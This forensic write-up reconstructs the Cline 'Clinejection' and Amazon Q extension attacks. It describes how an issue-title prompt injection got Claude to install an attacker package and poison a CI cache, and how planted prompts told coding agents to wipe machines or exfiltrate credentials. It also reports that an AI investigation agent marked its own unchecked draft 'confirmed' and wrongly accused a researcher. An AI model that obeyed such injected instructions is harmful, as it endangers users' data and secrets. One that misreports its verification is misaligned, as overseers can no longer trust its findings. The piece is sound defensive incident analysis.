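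The stored data came from the GitHub Actions cache, where jobs keep downloaded files so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. All workflows that run on a project's main branch share one cache, whatever their permissions. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub removes the least recently used entries once the cache passes 10 GB. Since November 2025 it has removed them immediately instead of waiting up to a day. A job with hardly any permissions can therefore fill the cache to force out the genuine entries, then save its own under the names that a more privileged job will look up, an attack called cache poisoning. The more privileged job then runs the planted code, which can access that job's secrets. Cline's ordinary release job didn't use the cache, but its nightly job did.

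A poisoned cache leaves evidence in two separate runs, as did the file left for the next agent in Novee's work on Codex. The secret may be stolen in a run that starts days after the one that planted the code, and the later run's log normally shows the name of the cache entry but not the workflow that saved it. GitHub lists when each entry was created, so an investigator could check which other workflows were running at that moment. But GitHub deletes entries that no job has used for a week, so the investigator has to check quickly.

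Khan's finding is good evidence that someone poisoned Cline's cache, but much weaker evidence that the token was stolen in those runs. He explains that the clean-up fails silently when the takeover is malformed or doesn't suit the machine, so the attacker's code may not have worked there. A successful takeover would have left a normal-looking run, which nobody would have flagged.

### The triage workflow and the staged test

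Any workflow on the main branch could have written to the cache, including one Cline had added on 21 December 2025, in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. Any GitHub user could start this workflow by opening an issue, and it pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt, so strangers could give Claude instructions. It also let Claude run shell commands, which the workflow at ambient-code had mostly ruled out. Its GitHub token could only read code and write to issues. Those limits protected the repository, but they did not stop the workflow from writing to the cache.

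Cline deleted the workflow on 9 February. Bargury's tool recovered it from the commit that had added it, though the commit hash it first took from Khan's post was one character short. The tool's output attributed this to a typo by Khan, but the model that summarised his post for the tool could just as easily have dropped the character. Either way, a hash that has passed through a language model needs checking before anyone concludes that a commit doesn't exist.

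Khan tested the weakness in a copy of the repository, with his own Anthropic key. He says his only change to the workflow was turning on detailed logging. His published log shows Claude Opus 4.5 calling the shell to install a package from the commit named in his issue title. Claude did this in every attempt, but Khan doesn't say how many he made. The attack works because installing a package can run a script inside it, and Claude had no chance to read that script first.

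He reported the problem to Cline on 1 January and followed up with emails and a direct message. Cline didn't deal with it until he published on 9 February, then removed the workflow within about half an hour. His test shows that the model would follow such a title in that workflow, but not that anybody had used one against Cline.

### Issue 8904

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found the issue's title in GH Archive. The issue and the account that filed it were gone from GitHub, but the archive still had the event for the issue's opening at 03:51:19 UTC on 28 January. The *Claude Code transcript* (2026) of his session with RAPTOR contains the raw record. The title starts as a complaint about performance, then becomes an instruction to install a helper package from a particular commit before using GitHub's command-line tool and to carry on triaging afterwards.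 The body is an almost empty bug report.

A second record, from five and a half minutes later, has the title "user error". If it were the only surviving record, the issue would look like a confused user's mistake.

The commit appeared to belong to Cline's repository, but it came from a fork that the account glthub-actions (the second letter is a lower-case L) had created twelve minutes before filing the issue. GitHub still served the commit. Its package.json contained a script that downloaded and ran a second script from a gist, a short file shared through GitHub. The account's gists were gone, and Bargury couldn't recover them. His list of indicators marks one as recovered "via preserved commits", but it seems that only the commit linking to the second script survived, not the script itself.

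Nobody has published what the attacker's code did on Cline's machine. Bargury describes the code poisoning the cache and the nightly job then leaking its tokens, but this description follows Khan's account of what an attacker could do. Bargury also lists a web address as the attacker's collection point. A later part of the *Claude Code transcript* shows that the address came from a comment the account had posted two days earlier in its own copy of an unrelated project, so the address doesn't show where Cline's secrets went.

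### Did Claude obey?

No published log shows Claude reading issue 8904 or running the installation. The run log should have expired at the end of April 2026, and Cline hasn't said whether it kept a copy. The post-mortem doesn't mention the issue. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done and then moves to the publication on 17 February.

There is still fair circumstantial evidence. The title closely resembles the ones Khan tested, down to the name of the helper package, and Claude followed the instructions in those every time. The attacker probably took the wording from Khan's copy of the repository, which had been public. Khan's test used nearly the same text on the same model, so it comes close to a replay of the attack.

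The second record for issue 8904 is a labelling event, though RAPTOR's summary describes it as glthub-actions closing the issue. Outsiders normally can't label issues in someone else's project. Two ordinary issues in the data received labels about three minutes after they opened, which looks like automation. If the triage agent applied those labels, it also finished processing issue 8904, but took nearly twice as long. An unrequested installation would explain the delay, but so would a slow machine. RAPTOR's stored copy lists the account behind the event as "unknown". The original row in GH Archive should name the account, so a single query could show whether it was the project's bot.

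The attack may also have started with a different issue. glthub-actions opened and closed several more between 28 and 31 January, with numbers up to 8990, and Khan's first suspicious nightly failure was on 31 January. If issue 8904 had poisoned the cache, the nightly run at about 02:00 on 29 January would have been the first to load it. A working attack could have passed unnoticed that night, but 8904 may also have failed and one of the later issues succeeded. Bargury published only the text of 8904, and the others are worth searching for in the same way.

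### The timeline in UTC

| Time (UTC) | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025, 08:13:14 | Cline adds the triage workflow | Commit |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness | Khan's timeline |
| 28 January, 03:39 | glthub-actions forks Cline's repository | GH Archive |
| 28 January, 03:51:19 | Issue 8904 opens | GH Archive |
| 28 January, 03:56:52 | The issue's title is now "user error" | GH Archive |
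| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly jobs fail silently | Run logs that Khan saw |
| 9 February, 23:42:45 | Cline merges the removal of the workflow | GitHub |
| 17 February, 11:26:51 | cline@2.3.0 appears | npm |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes 2.4.0 | npm |
| 17 February, 19:30 | Cline deprecates 2.3.0 | Advisory |
| 17 February, 22:18:19 | Cline publishes its advisory | GitHub |

The sources give these times in three zones. Cline's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces, uses Pacific time, eight hours behind UTC in February. It puts the fix at 11:23 AM, while Likhith, using a different zone, puts the attack at 11:26. To a reader who ignores the zones, the fix appears to precede the attack by three minutes.

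Bargury mostly uses US Eastern time, so he dates issue 8904 to 27 January, while GH Archive files it under the 28th. He also puts the advisory at 12:18 AM Eastern on 17 February, six hours before the release of the package it describes, but GitHub's timestamp is 5:18 PM Eastern that day. That is 12:18 AM on the 18th in a zone two hours ahead of UTC, so he may have mislabeled a local time as Eastern.

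RAPTOR converted npm's timestamp for the rogue release, a count of milliseconds since 1970, to 18:26:51 UTC, which is seven hours late. This mistake is the hardest to notice because RAPTOR also shifted the time of 2.4.0 by seven hours, so the attack still seemed to last eight hours. The only reliable check is to convert the raw number again.

Khan gives no time zone for the nightly failures. A job that starts at 02:00 UTC runs the previous evening in America, so his dates could be a day off.

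### What the record supports

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue package to npm token | Package metadata; Cline's knowledge of its own account | Documented, though npm's logs are private |
| Token to nightly job | The job had access to the token | Access documented, theft there inferred |
| Nightly job to poisoned cache | Silent failures and missing packages | Probable |
| Cache to triage workflow | Shared cache; Claude could run commands | Documented as possible, use inferred |
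| Triage workflow to issue 8904 | Title in GH Archive; Khan's staged test | Title documented, Claude's obedience inferred |
| Issue's author to publisher | Nothing direct | Unproven |

If the attacker stole the token this way, they did so before Cline's fix on 9 February, which stopped the publishing jobs from using the cache. Someone who learned of the weakness from Khan's post would have had about half an hour, and a nightly job would have had to start in that time. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an unknown actor exploiting the flaw eight days after the disclosure. That timing fits the package's publication but not the token's theft.

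The best sign that the token had already leaked is an anonymous email that Khan received on 10 February. Its sender claimed to hold working credentials for Cline on npm and on OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. Khan passed this on to Cline. A hoaxer who had read his post could have written the same thing, but the npm part of the claim is consistent with Cline's later finding that the exposed npm token was still active that day.

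The published accounts go further than the evidence supports in the last row of the table. RAPTOR's first report named Khan as the attacker, with high confidence. Its checker had rejected two earlier drafts, partly for citing evidence that didn't exist. The main agent then wrote a third draft, labelled it "confirmed" itself and wrote the final report without another check. The stage that re-fetches each piece of evidence never ran. Most of the case against Khan was that the attack resembled his tests, and the public copy of those tests explains the resemblance.

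Khan told Bargury on 18 February that two of the other accounts were his but glthub-actions was not. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes his later statement that he tested only on a mirror. His denial is also testimony, but the commit in his published test log came from one of the accounts he acknowledged, and nothing similar links him to glthub-actions.

After that, RAPTOR's working table gave low confidence to the claim that glthub-actions published cline@2.3.0, because no direct evidence connected the account to npm. Bargury's published summary nevertheless gives high confidence to an account in which the same actor opened the issue and published the package. The evidence supports the low rating, because whoever opened the issue could have sold or shared the token, and someone else could have used the same weakness in those weeks.

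### Auditing the releases

Cline also had to find out whether anyone had used its stolen credentials for something worse, such as tampering with its editor extension. The extension has more than five million installs, and automatic updates would have delivered a tampered version to users.

Cline described its first audit to Khan on 11 February. It covered npm, OpenVSX and Microsoft's marketplace for VS Code extensions. Cline said its own accounts had published all 41 npm versions in the period and that all of them matched the source code. Only the source code check is very useful, because cline@2.3.0 would have passed the account check.

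The second audit added the JetBrains marketplace and extended the period to 17 February. Cline matched every extension release to a tag in its repository and the workflow run that published it. For npm, it downloaded each package and compared the files with the source at the corresponding commit. It also checked that every commit on the main branch came from a team member or a reviewed pull request. It found no other unauthorised release.

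This check is good at catching releases made outside the pipeline, which have no tag or run, but weaker against releases that an attacker altered inside it. A nightly job that loaded a poisoned cache would still have been an authorised run at a genuine tag, yet it could have put the attacker's code into the extension. Rizwan describes comparing files for npm but not for the extensions. Such tampering seems unlikely, because the suspicious nightly runs failed and the ordinary release job never read the cache. Rebuilding the extension from source and comparing it with the nightly releases of those weeks would be a more direct test.

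The npm check may also have a gap. Rizwan says it covered the "original exposure window", which ended on 9 February according to the letter of 11 February. If he means the same dates, the check did not compare version 2.2.3 with its source. That version dates from 16 February, when the exposed token was still active, and Cline compared the rogue package against it. A valid provenance record for 2.2.3 would settle the matter by tying the package to a commit and a workflow run.

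### The token that stayed active

Cline began replacing its credentials soon after Khan's disclosure on 9 February. Rizwan says it replaced the tokens for both extension registries properly but deleted the wrong npm token. To check its work, Cline opened the organisation's token page on npm, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed one was still valid. Rizwan doesn't explain why, but one possibility is that the token belonged to the clinebotorg user account and the page covered only the organisation's own tokens.

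Cline replied on 11 February to the email that Khan had forwarded, saying that it had replaced all publishing credentials and that every earlier token was invalid. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, describes this as a second round of rotation. If so, the second round missed the same token as the first. The email had also claimed a working OpenVSX credential, which conflicts with Rizwan's statement that Cline had properly replaced that one on 9 February. Nobody has published a test that would show who was right.

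The token stayed active for another week. It could have been harmless by then if Cline had restricted token publishing after setting up trusted publishing for npm, as npm recommends. Plate infers from the metadata that Cline had left token publishing enabled. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases had used trusted publishing, but that is hard to reconcile with Cline's letter, where Cline says its own accounts published the 41 versions. The change to trusted publishing was probably recent and unfinished.

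On 17 February, Cline revoked the right token and closed the older route. It now requires staff to test that a revoked credential no longer works, or to match its fingerprint, instead of relying on a management page. An investigator can similarly test the exposed token itself with a harmless request, such as looking up which npm account it belongs to. If npm returns a name, the token still works.

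## The Amazon Q incident: from a released extension back to a commit

Someone published the rogue Cline package from outside Cline's release pipeline, so it matched no tag in the repository. Version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code would have passed a check for a matching tag, because Amazon itself built and released it on 17 July 2025. The extension had more than 964,000 installs, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). The release contained code that tried to start Amazon Q's command-line agent and have it wipe the user's machine and cloud account.

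AWS began its investigation with the entry route. Security researchers had reported a weakness in CodeBuild, its automated build service, and AWS then found that someone had already used it to change the extension. Michael Bargury, who later recovered the Cline issue, began with 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The story, published on 23 July, included claims by the person who said they had done it, and Bargury wanted to see the commits. He published his findings on his blog, mbgsec (2025), and his company Zenity republished them as Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*.

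### From the release to the packaging script

Comparing 1.84.0 with 1.83.0 shows which commits are new in the release. One of them, 678851b, changed the script that packages the extension. Its message describes a routine fix to code suggestions. Bargury found the same message and author date on another commit, d1959b9, which changes different files.

According to the security company Koi, which analysed the release, the 67-line change added a function to the script. The function acted only during production builds of Amazon Q, so test builds were clean. In a production build, it downloaded a file called extensionNode.bk from a tag named stability and saved it as extensionNode.ts, the source file for the extension's start-up code.

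Koi says the file came from a repository the attacker controlled, but the code Koi reproduces names Amazon's repository, aws/aws-toolkit-vscode. A network log of the build would therefore show only a download from the project's own repository. An alert for unfamiliar addresses would have missed it, but an alert for any download during packaging, which Koi also recommends, would have caught it.

The file at the stability tag contained the prompt. Commit 1294b38, credited to the account lkmanka58, replaced a harmless command in extensionNode.bk with one that started Amazon Q's command-line agent, approved all its tools in advance and kept it from asking questions. The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files, starting with the home folder, and then to use any AWS accounts set up on the machine to delete servers, storage and user accounts.

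| Time (UTC), 2025 | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52:36 | lkmanka58 files an issue calling Amazon Q deceptive | GH Archive |
| 13 July, 19:26:27 | Commit efee962, credited to atonaamz, adds a harmless extensionNode.bk | Commit |
| 13 July, 19:41:44 | The account aws-toolkit-automation creates the tag stability | GH Archive |
| 13 July, 20:10:57 | Commit 1294b38 puts the prompt in extensionNode.bk | Commit |
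| 13 July, 20:30:24 | Commit 678851b makes the packaging script download that file | Commit |
| 17 July, 20:29:22 | Amazon releases 1.84.0 | GitHub release |
| 18 July, 23:21:03 | Pull request 7710 reverts 678851b | GitHub |
| 19 July, 03:58:38 | Amazon releases 1.85.0 | GitHub release |
| 23 July, 14:02:16 | 404 Media publishes its story | Article |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin | AWS |

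The commit times are the least certain because Git takes both the author date and the commit date from the committer's own computer. The author date on 678851b was copied, so the 20:30 entry is useful only if it came from somewhere else, and Bargury doesn't say which field he used. GH Archive's push event would give GitHub's own time. In any case, the release shows that 678851b was in the code by the evening of 17 July.

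### Why the prompt never appeared on the main branch

A tag can point to a commit outside the main branch. The attacker put the prompt in such a commit, which the stability tag pointed to, and only the download function went into the main branch. The production build then fetched the prompt from the tagged commit. Someone who read every file on the main branch would have found nothing about deleting files.

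A reviewer could still have found the download function, because a packaging script that replaces a source file with a backup copy from an unexplained tag is odd enough to question. But the reviewer would have had to read the script itself, since the commit message was about something else and the test builds worked.

An investigator who has only the released extension can find the prompt by comparing the package's start-up code with the source at the release tag. The packaged code is compiled, which makes the comparison harder, but a long English paragraph about deleting files stands out. Rebuilding the extension is less reliable because a test build leaves the prompt out, and a production build today would look for a tag that someone has since deleted.

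Bargury recovered the tag's creation event from GH Archive. He thought the event's missing commit hash might mean an empty tag or a forced push, but tag creation events never include one. In a follow-up post on mbgsec, he explains that he found the prompt by looking up commit hashes from the archive, because GitHub still served those commits after the tag was gone.

The trace also has a gap, because the tag is 29 minutes older than 1294b38, the commit it delivered. Either someone moved the tag to the new commit, or the commit's date is wrong. Bargury's reconstruction has no record of the tag moving.

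It is also unclear who made the backup file. Bargury asks whether atonaamz was an innocent developer whose work the attacker used as cover, and he later told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attacker had taken over a file created by someone else. But the attacker may have made efee962 under the name atonaamz. The backup already contained a call that ran a harmless command where the prompt later went, as a trial run would. The push event for efee962 should show which account's credentials were used.

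### A prompt supplied by the tool itself

In the Pacman and Cline cases, the planted text was in an issue, and an agent working for someone else came across it. In the Amazon Q case, the extension's code would have started the agent and given it the prompt as its task, as if the user had typed it. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, labels this step a direct injection. It may be clearer to say that the attacker planted ordinary malicious code, and the code supplied the prompt.

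If the agent had run and kept a transcript, the destructive request would have been its first message, with no file or web page before it. An investigator who searched the user's project for the source of the request would have found nothing, because it came from the extension. The best clue would have been a session that nobody remembered starting, together with a process log showing that the editor had started it.

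A replay here would serve a different purpose, which is to test whether the model would have obeyed the prompt. That remains uncertain. Comparing runs with and without the prompt would show nothing useful, because removing it would remove the whole session. No published test seems to have corrected the attacker's error and run the prompt on the agent and model of July 2025. Koi writes that the attack "worked" because the instructions reached users, but nobody has shown that the agent would have followed them.

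In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a build tool distributed through npm, also prompted agents on developers' machines, but to find files worth stealing rather than to delete them. Wiz's *CodeBreach* groups the Nx and Amazon Q attacks together because each resulted from a small misconfiguration in an automated build.

The tampered Trivy extension, which appeared after hackerbot-claw stole Trivy's token in early 2026, went further. Cohen found in his analysis for Pillar that version 1.8.12 tried to start the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro whenever a developer opened a project. It turned off their approval prompts and discarded their output, so the developer saw nothing. A prompt of about 2,000 words presented the task as a compliance investigation and told the agents to collect passwords and keys and send them out through any channel they could find.

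Version 1.8.13 had a shorter prompt that told the agent to create a GitHub repository with a fixed name under the developer's account and put the results there. Cohen found no public repository with that name. He concludes that either nobody installed that version while it was available or the data was sent another way. But an agent could also have refused, or made the repository private. If a developer had found a public repository and deleted it, GH Archive might still have a record of its creation, so searching there would be a better test than searching GitHub.

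### A merged pull request or a stolen token

The person who claimed responsibility for the attack told 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request at the end of June from "a random account with no existing access" and had received "admin credentials on a silver platter". SC Media dates the pull request to 13 July, but the original article, as quoted by Bargury, gives that as the date the code was inserted.

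Many people took this to mean that Amazon's developers had accepted a malicious pull request. Corey Quinn wrote in his newsletter, Last Week in AWS, that the pull request "got merged" and mocked the review that let it through. Koi also describes a merged pull request that AWS later removed, so readers cannot check it.

AWS gives a different account in its two bulletins. In AWS-2025-015, AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), it says the extension's CodeBuild configuration held a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The bulletin AWS-2025-016, from AWS (2025), explains how such a token can be stolen:

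1. The attacker opens a pull request containing code of their choice.
2. CodeBuild builds the pull request automatically, which runs the code.
3. The code copies the memory of the build environment and finds the token that CodeBuild uses to access the repository.
4. If the token has write permission, the attacker uses it to commit directly to the repository.

AWS says an attacker used this technique to steal the token for the repositories of the AWS Toolkit for VS Code, which includes Amazon Q, and the AWS SDK for .NET.

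The attacker's story and AWS's account are fairly consistent. A stranger's pull request could have started the build that exposed the token, and that token would be the credentials the attacker claimed to have been given. The pull request didn't need to contain the destructive prompt or be merged. AWS's account is more credible than the story of a careless merge because AWS has the build logs and its account reflects badly on the company.

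That would put the fault in the set-up rather than in a reviewer's judgement. CodeBuild automatically ran strangers' code in an environment that held a token with write access to the repository. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that branch protections or signed commits might also have stopped the attack. Similar rules stopped the attacker at Datadog, and the Amazon Q attack depended on changing both the main branch and a tag.

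### The empty search for June

Bargury searched GH Archive for activity by lkmanka58 in the aws-toolkit-vscode repository in June 2025 and found none. This is weak evidence against the attacker's story, because the search covered only that account, and the "random" account the attacker mentioned could easily have been a different one. GH Archive also misses some events, and Bargury doesn't report how much of the repository's June activity it captured.

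He reports in his follow-up that he also found no deleted pull requests from June. That doesn't rule out the theft either, because the pull request used could still be on GitHub. According to The Stack, people who exploited the CodeBuild weakness would open a harmless-looking pull request, add a malicious commit, wait for the build to run, and then erase the commit with a force push.

A better search would list every pull request outsiders opened in June, then check the pushes to the forks they came from. Events from June 2025 predate GitHub's October cuts, so if the archive recorded the push, the hash of the erased commit should be in it. AWS also recommends looking for unusual activity by the credentials CodeBuild holds, since the attacker would have them.

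One example of such activity is the tag, which an Amazon automation account created on a Sunday, shortly before the malicious commits. Bargury noticed that the event lists the pusher as a user and concluded that a person had triggered the automation by hand. But GitHub uses that field only to distinguish user accounts from deploy keys, which are credentials tied to one repository. A thief using the automation account's token would leave the same record.

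Wiz's later attack on another AWS repository makes this explanation more plausible. In August 2025, its researchers took the CodeBuild token for the AWS SDK for JavaScript, which belonged to the project's automation account, and used it to invite their own GitHub account as an administrator. They could then have pushed to the main branch. If the Amazon Q attacker did the same, that would explain both how lkmanka58 could commit to the repository and why the attacker spoke of admin credentials, but nobody has published evidence of this.

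On 13 June, the lkmanka58 account created a repository called code_whisperer, after the former name of Amazon Q Developer, with an automated job that tried to take on an AWS role of the same name. The account and repository have since disappeared. Bargury read the code the day before it disappeared, and his description is now the main evidence of what it did. It suggests that the account was interested in AWS credentials before the attack, but doesn't show that this account stole the token.

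### What CVE-2025-8217 covers

A CVE number is a shared identifier for a particular security flaw. CVE-2025-8217 covers the malicious code in version 1.84.0 of the extension. NVD's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classes it as embedded malicious code, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* lists the extension as the only affected product.

The Stack instead uses CVE-2025-8217 for the CodeBuild weakness, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported. AWS probably caused the mix-up. In AWS-2025-016, it describes the token theft, writes that it has assigned CVE-2025-8217 "for this", and then refers readers to the bulletin on the extension.

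A company that searches its systems for the CVE will find computers with the old extension and can resolve the entry by updating them. The search won't find build projects that run strangers' pull requests where a powerful token is available. The CVE's medium severity score, 5.1 out of 10, also applies only to the code in the extension, which AWS considers inert.

After the incident, AWS added protections against memory copying to CodeBuild but missed one process, and Wiz used that process to take the JavaScript token. AWS has since protected that process too. Wiz warns that the token is still in memory and that the safest defence is not to build untrusted pull requests.

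### Whether any customer was harmed

Soon after the story broke, an AWS spokesperson told reporters that the company had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted". According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), AWS's first bulletin attributed this to incorrect formatting. AWS revised the bulletin on 25 July, saying it had inspected the code and found that it reached users but was "unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error". iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* points out that the revised account was more serious than the original, since the code had reached users' systems automatically.

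Other reports seem to contradict AWS. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, mentions people who reported that the code executed but caused no harm. Wiz writes that it ran on users' machines and failed because of a typo. The Stack writes that the prompt "could be seen executing on customer endpoints". None of the three reports includes a log or a witness's name.

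AWS's CVE description explains most of the conflict. According to the description, the added code does run when the extension starts in VS Code, but a syntax error prevents it from calling the command-line agent successfully, so the agent probably never received its task. The phrase "unsuccessful in executing" in AWS's bulletin doesn't make clear that the code ran, and a user who read only the bulletin could reasonably think that nothing had happened on their machine.

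The error was probably in the command that the extension passed on rather than in the extension's own code. A syntax error in the source would normally have stopped Amazon's build or kept the start-up file from loading, so the added code couldn't have run. AWS hasn't shown the faulty line. The attacker told 404 Media that the wiper was defective on purpose, as a warning. The code can't be used to check this claim, because an intentional mistake and a careless one would look the same.

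Quinn objected to AWS's assurance on other grounds. The prompt told the agent to log its deletions to CLEANER.LOG in the temporary folder on the user's machine. AWS can't read that folder, he argued, so it couldn't know that nothing had been deleted. This was a fair objection to the spokesperson's statement, which didn't explain why AWS was confident. It is a weaker objection to the later finding, because AWS could inspect the code without access to anyone's machine.

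Quinn also overlooks other places where harm would have left a record. The agent would have had to send the prompt to a model hosted by AWS, so AWS may have been able to search its records for the prompt's unusual wording. AWS hasn't said whether it did. CloudTrail, AWS's log of activity in a customer's account, would normally have an entry if the agent had shut down a server or deleted a user account. Customers can check this log themselves, but the default history goes back only 90 days.

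Deleted local files are harder to rule out. A missing log in the temporary folder proves little, because many systems clear that folder on restart, and an agent that failed partway through might never have written the log. Users who didn't have the separate command-line agent installed were probably safe even if the command worked.

The most direct test would be to run the release. Anyone who kept a copy of 1.84.0 can verify it against the checksum AWS published, install it in an isolated virtual machine with the Amazon Q agent of that month, and watch which programs start. Nobody seems to have published such a test. For now, the evidence favours AWS's conclusion that no customer lost data, but that evidence consists of AWS's own reading of the code and the absence of any known victim.

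### Five days between the fix and the bulletin

Amazon reverted 678851b late on 18 July UTC and released 1.85.0 about four and a half hours later. Bargury noticed that three people reviewed the pull request, which was unusual for the project. Version 1.84.0 had been the latest release for 31 and a half hours. Koi's figure of five days is the time from the malicious commit to the fix, and for most of that time there was no malicious release to install.

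AWS published its first bulletin at 6 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July (01:00 UTC on the 24th), almost five days after it released the fixed version, 1.85.0, and 11 hours after the 404 Media story. AWS says there that it identified the malicious commit before removing it and releasing 1.85.0, so by its own account it knew about the tampering throughout those days. *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, an article in The Information, points out that an earlier notice would have let customers check their computers sooner. AWS hadn't explained the delay on the record when the article appeared.

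Two press accounts contain date errors that obscure the delay. AWSInsider dates the bulletin to 19 July, the day of the fixed release. Toulas reports that AWS started its investigation on 23 July and released 1.85.0 the next day. The release page and the reverting pull request on GitHub contradict both accounts.

The bulletin can also mislead readers, because AWS replaced its text but kept the original date of 23 July. AWS added the explanation about CodeBuild two days later, so anyone who treats the current text as the first announcement will date the disclosure of the stolen token two days too early. The original wording survives mainly in news reports. Amazon did not reserve the CVE number until 25 July, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025).

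### What AWS has not published

Bargury sent AWS's critics a useful set of questions through The Stack, which listed five that the company had left open. The bulletins don't answer them, and they leave out several other facts that an outside investigator would need:

- **The theft of the token.** AWS hasn't identified the pull request or the commit that extracted it, or given the date.
- **The token's permissions.** It isn't clear whether the token worked only in the two named repositories or also in others belonging to AWS.
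- **Other exposed repositories.** AWS names two where someone stole a token. Bargury believes that the same weakness affected more of them, and he asks for how long.
- **Deleted evidence.** AWS hasn't said which issues, pull requests or other records it asked GitHub to remove.
- **The method of detection.** AWS found the theft through its own searches but hasn't shared them, so other CodeBuild customers can't repeat them.
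- **The route to the main branch.** AWS says the attacker committed the code with the token, but not which account pushed 678851b or who created and moved the stability tag.
- **The .NET library.** The attacker had the token for this repository too, and AWS doesn't describe what they did there, if anything.
- **The number of affected users.** AWS hasn't said how many people ran 1.84.0 or exactly when it removed that version from the marketplace.

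AWS disclosed more after Wiz reported its attack on the JavaScript library. It said it had audited the logs of all its public build repositories and the related CloudTrail logs, and that nobody else had exploited the flaw Wiz found. That flaw was in the filter that controlled who could start a build, so the audit doesn't establish whether anyone besides the Amazon Q attacker had stolen a token in the months before.
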